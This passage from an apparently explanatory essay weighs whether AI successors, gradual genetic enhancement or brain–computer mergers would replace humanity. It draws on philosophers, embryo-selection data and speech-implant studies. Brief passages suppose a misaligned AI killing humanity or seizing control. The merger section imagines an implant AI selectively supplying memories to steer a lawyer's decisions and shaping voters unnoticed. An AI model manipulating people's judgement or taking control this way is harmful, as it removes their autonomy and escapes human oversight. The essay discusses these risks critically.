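Erler also doubts that the rogue system would be a worthy heir. In the standard scenarios, it is a tool that pursues a badly specified goal. For example, a system told to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible might give everyone cancer to speed up the research. Its designers would have had no reason to give it the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor. Erler accepts that it may be wise to plan for the worst, but worries that preparing successors would divert effort from preventing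 extinction.

### Chosen and accidental successors

People who defend succession usually describe a successor chosen for its good qualities, but a failed attempt at alignment would leave whatever system it happened to produce. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) compares two futures. In one, AIs with recognisable hopes live alongside people for a while, then settle the galaxy, where they make art, argue about politics and remember humans fondly. In the other, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone and erases all records of human history.

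Alexander expects the default outcome to lie somewhere in between, and says that the AIs he would be comfortable leaving the future to "won't appear by default". Making a worthy successor takes much the same work as making an AI that people can trust with decisions about the future, so anyone who wants such a successor has a reason to solve alignment first. A participant in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* similarly argues that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own arbitrary goals and not anybody's wellbeing. Another participant replies that it might still be very good at securing its own wellbeing if its makers had given it that goal. That is possible, but such an AI could also wipe out humanity in the process.

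A successor's good qualities are not enough if it takes over by force. Alexander imagines a fleet of aliens coming to kill all humans and seize the Earth's resources. They are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and are more advanced than we are. He bets that even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, would fight them. He adds that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

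Successors might also lack consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça think the robot successors they imagine probably would not be conscious as humans are, but still see some value in them. The robots could preserve knowledge, treat one another well and even make sacrifices, as Klara does. They might also restart life from its chemical components, eventually leading to new conscious beings.

Erler thinks few of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, with encyclopaedic knowledge or superb skill at the piano but no awareness of anything. He also doubts that a world without experience would have much value, even if programs like DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero greatly advanced its science and culture. If he is right, the best reason to build unconscious successors is the chance that they would bring conscious life back. Such successors would also be strange heirs, because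 parents hope their children will enjoy what they inherit, and these machines couldn't enjoy anything.

People might have to decide whether to step aside without knowing whether the successors they had built were conscious. Shiller assumes that conscious machines are possible, but he calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had made them. If that doubt is justified, humanity might give way to machines that have no experiences at all.

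### Moral weight and relatedness

Shiller treats wellbeing impartially, while Panickssery relies on a preference that she does not try to derive from a moral theory. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants a theory that allows for both. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a September essay for AI Frontiers, he criticises total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of wellbeing regardless of who enjoys it. He argues that, on this view, if AIs could get more pleasure than humans out of the same resources, people should give the resources to AIs, even if that left humans with none.

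He sets out his alternative in *Eigenism* (2026), named after the German word for "own". An agent should judge an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how closely each individual is connected to the agent:

S = Σ c × w

Here w is an individual's wellbeing and c is connectedness, the share of the agent's identity that the individual carries. Identity includes memories, relationships, values and projects. An egoist sets c at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same c. Hendrycks takes a position between these, treating an identity as a collection of pieces of information and dividing the credit for each piece among all who carry it. If two people share a private memory, each gets half the credit. A person gets almost no credit for speaking English because so many others speak it.

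In his rough estimates for a typical person, the person's own share is 0.577, a spouse's is 0.093, an only child's is 0.085 and each parent's is 0.026. A foreign stranger's is less than a trillionth. An AI companion with a long shared history has a share of 0.070 if it is sentient and zero if it is not.

These figures support some versions of the offspring argument more than others. Training on public writing makes an AI barely related to anyone, because it shares that culture with billions of people and every other AI trained on it. Years of life shared with a person could make it a closer relative of that person than a parent is. Eigenism therefore gives people a reason to resist replacement by generic machines, but it also gives some machines a stronger claim on their human companions than nearly all other humans have.

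Hendrycks argues that dividing the credit in this way "prevents replacement". Take a community of N people, each with wellbeing w, and add M newcomers with wellbeing v who share only a generic fraction g of the community's identity. Everyone now splits the credit for the generic part, so the value of the outcome changes by about

M/(N + M) × g × (v − w)

M/(N + M) never exceeds 1, however large M becomes, so the newcomers cannot outweigh everyone else through numbers alone. If they are less happy than the people already there, v − w is negative and adding them makes things worse.

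But successionists like Shiller hope for successors who are happier than we are, which would make v − w positive. By the same arithmetic, even outright replacement can be an improvement. Before the change, the community's connectedness adds up to 1 and the outcome is worth w. If only the newcomers remain, it is worth g × v, which is higher if they are more than 1/g times as happy as the humans. If g is 1 per cent, they need to be over a hundred times as happy, and Hendrycks himself imagines a machine with euphoria thousands of times more intense than humans can experience. He says that such a machine would have no connection to the community, but one trained on the community's writing would have some. So under the basic version of his theory, replacing humanity with vast numbers of barely happy successors would not be an improvement, but replacing it with ecstatic ones could be. An optional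 version, which gives less weight to extra wellbeing for those who are already well off, would raise the threshold.

Bentham's Bulldog raises more basic objections in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. Similarity does not seem to matter in itself, since nobody deserves more concern for sharing your favourite colour. Dividing the credit among copies implies that if many copies of a man are already being tortured, creating more tortured copies adds almost nothing bad. The theory also gives the wrong reason for loving a child, since parents should help her for her own sake and not because she is partly them. It could even imply that a parent should save a stranger's child over their own if the stranger's child happened to be more similar. This last objection is weaker when the parent has raised their own child, because their shared history counts for a lot, but it is harder to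 dismiss when their child is a newborn.

A participant in the forum discussion noticed that Hendrycks's estimates give the family dog about three-quarters of the combined weight of all 7.8 billion foreign strangers. Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative, but better data would have to change them enormously to make that conclusion acceptable. People can defend partiality without accepting that conclusion if they hold that everyone's wellbeing matters equally but that parents may still put their own children first, within limits. Panickssery's argument against replacement requires little more than this.

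### Displacement by de novo AI on the six tests

The results for an AI that remains after alignment fails differ from those for Shiller's best case, in which conscious, well-meaning machines take over as people gradually stop having children.

| Test | Accidental successor | Chosen successor |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Fails if the AI kills people, as in the standard scenarios | Fails, but only because everyone eventually dies of natural causes |
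| Personal identity | Fails | Fails |
| Lineage | Fails | Fails, unless upbringing can take the place of birth |
| Inheritance of values | Fails, except by luck | Can pass |
| Control | Fails | Fails, unless the machines count as continuing humanity |
| Consent | Fails | Can pass for people alive at the time |

The accidental successor is a clear case of replacement. The chosen successor is harder to classify, because if upbringing can take the place of birth, it could pass on lineage and control as well as values. Adoption shows that upbringing can make someone a family's child, but the rest of the family isn't expected to die out when the child joins. Shiller's best case is more like a couple who decide not to have children and leave their house to someone they admire. Their family ends even if they are right to do this and the new owner takes excellent care of the house.

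## Whether gradual enhancement can add up to replacement

In Shiller's best case, the human line ends peacefully. Gradual enhancement continues it, since every enhanced person has human parents, and nobody has to make way for anyone else. But people who kept improving themselves might eventually have descendants with as little in common with us as Shiller's machines. How soon that could happen depends on how much the technology can change a person, which at present is not very much.

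### What enhancement can do now

Drugs are the most familiar form of enhancement. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) mentions modafinil, which can improve thinking even in people with above-average IQs, and antidepressants that can lift a healthy person's mood. These drugs adjust abilities that people already have. Life extension would change much more, but its advocates have a record of predicting it too early. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* recalls that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected technologies that reverse ageing to arrive in the 2010s, but they did not.

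Companies already sell embryo selection to couples using in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A company reads each embryo's DNA, and the parents choose which to implant. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (December 2026) reported that the start-up Nucleus Genomics offers to screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict traits such as height and intelligence.

Predicting traits is much harder than finding a mutation in a single gene. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, explains that a variant linked to height might add 0.1 to 1 millimetre, so companies combine many variants into a "polygenic score". On average, these scores explain about 10 per cent of the variation in a trait, and ranking embryos works best with at least five embryos. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated that current evidence did not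 support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of such screening.

The gains in intelligence would be modest even if the scores work as their makers report. *Embryo selection*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the methods of 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 3 IQ points, with an upper limit of about 9. The company Herasight has since built a better score. According to *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, it explains 16.4 per cent of the variation in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But siblings have only half the genetic variance of the wider population, as The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out, so a score has less to work with among one couple's embryos. The best of ten random draws lies about 1.54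 standard deviations above the average, and one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, which gives an expected gain of roughly

1.54 × √(0.164 ÷ 2) × 15 ≈ 6.6 points

Nucleus projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain over an average embryo would be about 7 points. The real gain could be smaller, because these scores partly reflect family background, which siblings share. The promised health gains are also small. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports Herasight's claim that most customers gain one to four years of healthy life. In the post's test on twenty embryos, the healthiest gained 1.66 years.

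Gene editing could in principle go further, because parents would no longer be limited to the embryos they happened to produce. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. Changing a trait like intelligence would require a great many edits at once. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says this "may be quite a few years away".

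### Bostrom and Agar on becoming posthuman

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) counts someone as posthuman if they have at least one capacity far beyond the human range, whether in healthspan (the ability to stay healthy and active), cognition or emotion. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. The second claim needs a separate argument because changing into someone with a better life is not always good for the person who changes. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, but if Bloggs turned into Haydn, he would lose his memories, goals and character, and might cease to exist.

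Bostrom imagines someone becoming posthuman gradually. Her bad knee heals, her concentration improves, and she gives up television to play the saxophone in a jazz band. On her 170th birthday, she and her friends speak a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts no present human could have. Bostrom thinks she is most likely to remain the same person if the changes add capacities without removing old ones, come slowly, and leave her memories, many of her basic desires and her relationships in place. It also helps if she chooses each step freely, can still use her old capacities, and sees the change as part of her own life story.

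Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult's mind is far more capable than the infant's mind it grew from, and she remembers nothing of her infancy, yet nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up. Any standard of identity strict enough to rule out becoming posthuman would probably rule out growing up too. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks great change must destroy a person. It is weaker as a reason to want a particular change, because parents know what adulthood is like and nobody yet knows what it is like to be posthuman. An infant also has no marriage or life's work to lose. Bostrom accepts that the change could be bad for a man devoted to his wife if she desperately wants him to stay human, but treats this as a special case.

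The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks nearly everyone would lose something important. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what is humanly possible now, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. Running a marathon in fifteen minutes or living for a thousand years would be radical. Agar agrees that radically enhanced scientists would make great discoveries, but he objects that people also value activities for their own sake, and radical enhancement would take that value away. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Someone with Deep Blue's abilities on a chip in her brain could compete with Deep Blue, but she would miss Kasparov's experience of developing his talent over many years.

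Agar also fears that radical enhancement would threaten personal identity. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) summarises his argument that radically enhanced people would find their earlier lives boring and irrelevant and would tend to forget them. Agar illustrates the danger with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people while they sleep. The victims keep their memories but adopt the aliens' values, and they think life is now enormously better. Their enthusiasm is poor evidence that it is, because they judge by the aliens' values. Agar therefore wants people to assess radical enhancement by the values they hold now.

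The reviewer finds much of this speculative. People who were bored by our hardest mathematical problems could look for harder ones. Agar doubts that memory could preserve a person's identity for 200 years, but he ignores the possibility of enhancing memory too. These replies weaken Agar's predictions, but they don't affect his point about standards. Bostrom's conditions partly answer that point, since the film's victims neither chose the change nor kept their basic desires. The remaining dispute is whether anyone could become a thousand times more intelligent and still satisfy those conditions.

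### The argument from small steps

Brennan thinks Agar's acceptance of moderate enhancement offers a way around Agar's objections to radical enhancement. A society could make a moderate improvement, wait until it becomes normal, and then make another. After enough rounds, people would have abilities that Agar would call radical, although nobody would have gone through a radical change. Children born late in the process would need all the accumulated enhancements, so Brennan would provide many of them before birth or in infancy. People remember almost nothing from before age three, so he thinks there would be no established self to disrupt.

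This is a reasonable answer to Agar's worry about individuals. The argument from small steps is the broader claim that if each change is harmless, all of them together are harmless. That does not follow if "harmless" means only that each loss is too small to matter much. If each step keeps 99 per cent of what matters about being human, the share left after n steps is 0.99ⁿ.

| Steps | Share of what matters that remains |
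|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

With one step per generation, every generation could truthfully say that it had kept almost everything its parents had.

The calculation treats what matters as a single quantity and assumes that each step removes the same proportion and that nothing lost comes back. Small losses can add up to an almost total loss under these assumptions, but they don't have to under others. If the first step removed 1 per cent and each later loss were half the size of the one before, about 98 per cent would remain however many steps people took. If the changes affected only a fifth of what matters and left the rest, including love and curiosity, intact, at least 80 per cent would always remain.

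The sum also counts every replaced trait as a loss. A woman who replaces her failing memory with a better one still remembers her wedding, and may remember it better than she would have otherwise. Pugh and colleagues explore when a change is a loss through the work of G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who held that we have reason to keep valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. They point out that All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's examples, remained itself when its scholars moved from quills to typewriters and then to computers, but that turning its chapel into a gym would threaten its identity. In their view, a change respects what is already valuable when it continues the thing's form and function and does not break with its history. A gradual change can still fail this test, since a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would be just as out of place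 if it were built slowly.

Cohen was reluctant to remove even envy from human nature, because he thought our faults help make us the creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues respond with the case of Charles, whose pathological envy is straining his marriage and who takes a drug to reduce it. He loses a trait to keep something he values far more. Cohen also found it ghastly to imagine a man replacing his own flesh with artificial parts, and proposals to replace neurons one by one raise the same worry. Anyone who says that a step loses 1 per cent of what matters is therefore judging which traits matter and whether their replacements preserve them.

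### Stopping, judging and reversing

Nobody has to take all 500 steps. Brennan wants long intervals between rounds, with scientific supervision, a democratic say for each generation and a permanent option to stop. He thinks society should not take the next step if the only one available is radical. People who noticed a serious loss after ten steps could stop with 90 per cent of what matters intact.

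But they would have to notice it, and each generation would judge the next step by values that earlier steps had already altered. This is a slower version of the problem in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Brennan concedes that radically enhanced descendants might feel little connection to us. Even if our ancestors had evolved from *Homo erectus* only a few hundred years ago, he says, we would still look to *Homo sapiens* for our cultural history. He accepts this loss as part of the progress that people would have chosen. A society could make the loss less likely by comparing each generation's values with a record of what much earlier generations valued, and not just with its parents' values.

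Some steps are also hard to reverse. People can stop taking a drug, but they can't undo the selection of an embryo that has become a person. Competition also makes enhancement hard to stop. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel 2026) argues that screening companies press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. A family that refuses may put its child at a disadvantage if others continue, and competition with AI could add to the pressure.

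*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how competition could eliminate what people value without anyone wanting that result. Humans enjoy jokes, friendship, art and sport because the dispositions behind them were useful in our evolutionary past. If the future rewarded only repetitive, high-intensity work, beings that still made time for these things would slowly lose ground to those that didn't. Bostrom does not predict this, but he argues that if conditions did favour it, only worldwide coordination could prevent it. Individual families would then not really have the option to stop.

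Defenders of enhancement can reply that history has already changed humanity greatly. Pugh and colleagues cite the rise in average IQ scores over the past few generations and the long decline in violence, and few people regret either. *Technology will destroy human nature* argues that the fundamentals have nonetheless stayed the same. People now watch stories on television instead of hearing them round a campfire, but they still tell stories, enjoy company and remain distinct individuals. History therefore shows that a great deal can change while nearly everything that matters survives. It gives less reassurance about direct changes to the brain, because people who watch television have much the same brains as people who sat round campfires.

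### Human generations and AI generations

Genetic enhancement gives people plenty of time to judge its results, because they appear only as fast as children grow up. A child born from an embryo selected today will not be an adult until the mid-2040s. At one step per 30-year generation, 100 steps would take 3,000 years. Even if every couple in the world selected embryos and each generation gained 7 IQ points, raising the average by 30 points would take about 130 years. The average person would then be as intelligent as someone in the top 2 or 3 per cent today, an enhancement Agar would still call moderate.

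AI developers, by contrast, often release new systems within months of the last. Even at one AI generation a year, 30 would arrive before one generation of selected children grew up and became parents. Anyone who fears replacement this century therefore has far more reason to worry about AI than about embryo selection. Enhancement could speed up, since adults can take drugs without waiting for a new generation and AI could accelerate medicine, as Amodei hopes. But if people enhanced themselves that quickly, they would lose the long intervals for reflection that Brennan's defence depends on.

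### Gradual enhancement on the six tests

The results for an adult who changes during her own life differ from those for a line of descendants who change over many generations.

| Test | An adult who becomes posthuman | Descendants after many small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Passes, if the treatments are safe | Fails for people now alive, unless life extension succeeds |
| Personal identity | Passes if Bostrom's conditions hold | Fails, as with any descendants |
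| Lineage | Passes | Passes |
| Inheritance of values | Passes if she keeps her basic desires | Uncertain, because small losses may add up |
| Control | Passes | Passes unless competition dictates the steps |
| Consent | Can pass | Mostly fails, since nobody can ask an embryo |

Even the adult's consent is not certain. Agar expects that few healthy and comfortable people would risk their remaining years in early trials of life extension, so researchers would pay the poor and desperate to take part.

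Ordinary generational change also fails the tests of survival, personal identity and consent, so failing them does not make enhancement across generations a form of replacement. Enhancement could still become replacement if it failed the tests of values or control. If our distant descendants worked without rest and no longer saw any point in friendship or music, they would have replaced us and humanity would have ended, even though the line of parents and children was unbroken and no outsider had displaced anyone.

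## What a brain–computer merger would consist of

Genetic enhancement takes effect only as children grow up, but a surgeon can connect a computer to an adult's brain in a few hours. Dozens of people already have such implants, which do far less than the merger that people in Silicon Valley talk about. That merger could mean anything from a new input device to a new brain.

### From neurons to words

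A brain–computer interface records brain activity, works out what the person is trying to do and carries it out, for example by moving a cursor. The best-documented user is a man researchers call T15. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, has left him paralysed and unable to speak intelligibly. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly two years of his life with an implant.

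In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of a man's cortex that controls the muscles of speech, close enough to detect individual neurons firing. Other interfaces give up some of this detail for safety. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Neurons to Conversation* that a grid on the brain's surface disturbs less tissue but picks up the blended activity of many cells. A device inside a blood vessel is easier to implant but gets a weaker signal, and sensors outside the head need no surgery but generally lose precision or speed.

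When T15 tries to talk, his brain still produces commands for his lips and tongue. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts this activity into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English. Language models then search a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the most likely sequence that fits the sounds. When he finishes a sentence, a large language model ranks the best candidates, and the top-ranked one appears on his screen. A synthetic voice modelled on his old one can read it out. The system typically takes about 1.8 seconds to finalize a sentence, including 1.6 seconds for the language models. A separate decoder moves a cursor when he imagines moving his right hand.

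Information gets back to T15 only through his eyes and ears. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out that speech implants remain one-way, while some other devices send signals into the brain. Deep brain stimulation, for example, treats tremor with electrical pulses. Some prosthetic limbs work in both directions, as *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes. The system decodes an intention, moves the limb and returns a sense of touch by stimulating the nervous system. These signals are crude by the standards of a merger. Stimulation can make a finger seem to tingle, but nobody knows how to use it to implant a specific memory, such as the memory of a contract.

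The user and the decoder also adapt to each other. T15 began by voicing his attempts at speech, then found it less tiring to mouth the words silently, and his speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50. Meanwhile the decoder kept retraining on his latest sentences. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that when both change at once, it is hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the user, the decoder or the language model.

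### What the implants can do

Speech implants make far fewer mistakes than they did five years ago. The following results, each from one participant, come from *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) and from Card and colleagues.

| Published | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 | 15 | 25.6% |
| 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% |
| 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| 2024 | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
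| 2026, voiced attempts | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| 2026, silent attempts | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives speeds of 36 words per minute for typing on a smartphone and 160 for natural conversation. T15 communicated at six or seven words per minute using his earlier methods.

The low error rates come from tests in which T15 repeated sentences from a screen. At home he used the system for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job and produced nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words per minute. He judged 53 per cent of his sentences at home exactly right at the first attempt, corrected another 13 per cent himself and rated 26 per cent mostly correct, which leaves about 8 per cent wrong. He judged strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error, and often ran several sentences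 together, which created more chances for decoding errors.

He controlled the cursor at 2.9 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. Under the usual formula, each correct choice on a grid of 196 squares counts as log₂(195) ≈ 7.6 bits, so he was hitting the right square about once every 7.6 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 2.6 seconds.

Most decoders learn from a single brain, which makes them slow to set up. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe one that learned from six people at once and made about half as many errors as decoders trained on one person each. Its error rate for a new user fell below 7 per cent after fewer than 200 sentences. A single implant can also do several jobs. In *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, people with an implant on the brain's surface made an avatar talk and gesture at the same time.

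Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, uses a robot to sew fine threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the cortex. In January 2024 it gave its first implant to Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. The implant lets him control a cursor, which he uses to play chess, shop and send messages. Neuralink reported in 2024 that he had reached 8 bits per second, not far short of its own engineers using a mouse. Cursor control is much less than Vance describes in *The Merge*, which says that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" while other people use it through chat windows.

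More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) reports that in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration gave the company permission for a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. The implant remains experimental. Neuralink is also testing whether it can turn imagined speech into sound, although *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) notes that peer-reviewed data are still to come.

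### Merge Labs

These devices serve people who have lost movement or speech. Merge Labs, announced in January 2026, wants to build one that healthy people would choose to use. The company grew out of a project at Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that images the brain with ultrasound. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes the company's aim as connecting people seamlessly with AI.

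OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that OpenAI joined Merge Labs' first funding round and will work with the company on AI models for science. It lists Sam Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* adds that OpenAI's share of the $252 million is not public. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites an earlier Financial Times report that Altman would not personally invest.

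An electrode detects only the neurons next to it, so covering the whole brain would require a lot of surgery. Merge Labs hopes to use ultrasound, which reaches many centimetres into the brain and can resolve details a tenth of a millimetre across. But a cube of cortex that size contains a few dozen neurons, and ordinary ultrasound measures what they are doing only indirectly, through changes in blood flow that lag behind the neurons' activity. The company therefore wants to put proteins into neurons to make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect.

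Merge Labs's founders have not explained how they would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* presumes they would use gene therapy, and says that no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. The dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might stay outside the head. One founder, Alex Blania, expects the work to take many years, so Merge Labs is better understood as a research programme than as a company about to release a product.

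OpenAI's announcement also calls for AI to infer what users intend from "limited and noisy signals". The noisier the signal, the more of the user's meaning the AI has to supply, and if it supplies enough, it starts to do some of the user's thinking.

### A faster link to an outside AI

The mildest form of merger gives people a faster way to use an AI that remains separate from them. T15 could already dictate a question to a chatbot and read the answer, so this form exists for some paralysed people. It does not yet exist for anyone who can talk, because T15's 56 words per minute is about a third of the speed of conversation. An implant for healthy people would have to be faster than speech. To speed up the answers as well, it would have to deliver them in a way that is faster than reading.

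With this kind of link, the person makes the decisions, because she frames the question, reads the reply and can ignore it. The AI may still mislead her, but it could also do that through a laptop, and she can look for its influence as she would with any adviser.

The decoder raises harder cases. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe an implant for handwriting that got 94.1 per cent of characters right from brain activity alone and more than 99 per cent with a language model. The extra accuracy came from the model's knowledge of what people usually write, which is less helpful when users want to write something unusual. One of T15's sentences came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", and he rated it mostly correct. Because a fluent sentence has no garbled words for readers to notice, only T15 could know that it was wrong.

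T15 can catch words he didn't intend because he forms the sentence first and then sees the result. Khajehnejad and colleagues think an AI becomes a "co-author" once it chooses the tone, paraphrases, or predicts how a sentence will continue. They want interfaces to mark which words the brain signals support and which the model inferred, and to let users undo mistakes quickly.

### An AI that takes part in thinking

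If an implant supplied a lawyer's memories of contracts from a data centre, the AI would contribute before she made up her mind, so she would have no finished sentence to compare with the output. No such implant exists. It would have to read half-formed thoughts, which involve many regions of the brain, and add meaningful content to them. Researchers have recovered the gist of stories from brain scans, but reading a private judgement about a settlement would be much harder. Khajehnejad and colleagues also warn that the more abstract the content a decoder looks for, the more easily the language model's predictions can outweigh the evidence from the brain. An implant that read meanings would therefore rely more on guesswork than one that reads commands to the tongue.

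Suppose the lawyer is deciding whether her client should accept an offer. The AI reminds her of three clients who refused similar offers and lost in court, but not of the two who refused and won. She reasons carefully from what she remembers and recommends accepting. Nobody overruled her, and she would say the decision was hers, but the AI's choice of memories settled it. She might even seem to have more control than before by Chin and colleagues' definition, because she now achieves her goals more reliably. However, the AI may also have shaped those goals.

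A human assistant could mislead her in the same way, but she would know that the assistant had chosen the cases, and she could ask for others. Memories from an implant would not be marked as the implant's selection unless its designers added a label.

A much simpler device has already changed someone's musical taste. In 2014 the psychiatrists Mantione, Figee and Denys described a man they had treated for obsessive–compulsive disorder with deep brain stimulation. Some months later he developed a passion for the music of Johnny Cash, which had not particularly interested him before. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Because the new taste came and went with the stimulation, his doctors could attribute it to the device.

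The lawyer could run a similar test by switching the AI off for a month and then looking at the offer again. If she had the same facts in front of her but now wanted to refuse, the AI had probably been influencing more than her memory.

The test would become less reliable with time, because her brain would adapt to the implant. After ten years, switching the AI off would not return her to how she was before the surgery. She might feel confused and slow without it, and be relieved to have it back, whether or not it had been good for her. She would be more likely to notice a change if she had written down what she cared about before the operation, kept a log of what the AI supplied, and asked old friends whether she still seemed like herself. None of these checks is conclusive, since people also change for ordinary reasons, and her friends might have implants too.

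The company behind the AI would also have some power over her decisions. Unlike an update to a word processor, an update to this implant could change how she weighs reasons. If millions of voters had the same model, a small bias in what it brought to mind could swing an election without any of them feeling pressured. In the worst case, an AI with goals of its own could take control of a society whose members all believed they were making the decisions. Khajehnejad and colleagues want developers to remain accountable for updates, and users to be able to inspect, correct and delete whatever the system remembers about them. Those rules would help if users could still judge what they found.

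### AI components in place of brain tissue

In the most extreme kind of merger, electronics would take over the work of the brain itself. Cochlear implants already do the work of damaged cells in the inner ear, but nobody has a prosthetic cortex. Its parts would have to reproduce what neurons do, including their thousands of connections and the way those connections change with learning. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Giving each one an electrode would take about 340 million times as many electrodes as T15 has, and those electrodes would still only record the neurons' activity.

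The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that people who replaced enough of their brains might end their own lives while believing they were improving them. For example, a woman might replace a failing memory region with a chip, then the regions that handle attention, then the rest, with each chip working better than the tissue it replaced. The resulting person would be quicker and more patient, and her family would be delighted, but by Schneider's argument the original woman might be dead.

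Schneider sees two ways the woman might be gone. The chips might not support consciousness, in which case her experience would have shrunk with each operation while her behaviour stayed normal. Or the chips might support consciousness, but the changes might be so large that the conscious person is somebody new. Schneider raises the second worry against transhumanists who think a person is a pattern of information. Radical enhancement alters that pattern, and they rarely say how much it can change before the person is gone.

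Defenders of psychological continuity have a good answer to the worry about large changes. People change enormously between the ages of 20 and 70, and their cells replace most of their molecules. If the woman remembers her life after each operation, keeps her projects and loves the same people, the chain between her earlier and later selves is intact, and the total amount of change does not matter. On this view, her surgeons should preserve her memories, projects and attachments, so a chip that improved her concentration but left her indifferent to her children would be a bad one.

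The answer does not remove the worry about consciousness. A chip could store the facts of her wedding and produce the right words about it without anyone remembering the day. Psychological continuity would be lost in that case if it requires experiences. If it requires only the right information and behaviour, it may not be what people want when they want to survive. Animalists would disagree with both sides about what happened to her, because they think the living animal could survive with an artificial cortex much as it does with an artificial hip, even if it no longer had a mind.

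Schneider proposes testing the chips by letting one temporarily take over part of a conscious person's brain and asking her whether anything is missing from her experience. People who lose part of their visual field after a stroke can often report the gap, and she might notice a faulty chip in the same way. But if the chip sent the rest of the brain exactly the same signals as the old tissue, the areas that produce speech would receive the same input, and she would say that everything was fine whether or not it was. So although the test could detect some faulty chips, it couldn't establish that a perfect imitation was safe.

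So a person in this position could not rely on her own sense that she was still there, and her friends would have even less evidence. That is a strong reason to add components alongside living tissue rather than remove the tissue, at least until we understand consciousness much better. People need not refuse an implant like T15's on these grounds, since it leaves nearly all of his brain as it was.

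Even if she survives, who makes her decisions depends on what the chips do. She would still make them herself if the chips only reproduced her old way of thinking. But chips that improved her thinking would do so by someone's standard, and if that standard were the manufacturer's, she would have the same problem as the lawyer and be unable to turn the chips off.

### Merger on the six tests

| Test | A faster link | An AI that takes part in thinking | AI in place of brain tissue |
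|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Passes, if the surgery is safe | Passes, if the surgery is safe | Uncertain, since the chips might not support consciousness |
| Personal identity | Passes | Passes, unless the AI transforms her character | Disputed |
| Lineage | Passes | Passes | Passes, because she began as a human |
| Inheritance of values | Passes | Depends on how the AI influences her | Depends on what the chips preserve |
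| Control | Passes | Fails if the AI in effect sets her goals | Fails if the manufacturer or the AI does |
| Consent | Can pass | Can pass at first, but is hard to renew | Doubtful, since nobody can tell her whether she would survive |

All three degrees pass the lineage test, even if the result is a brain made entirely of chips that has no experiences at all.

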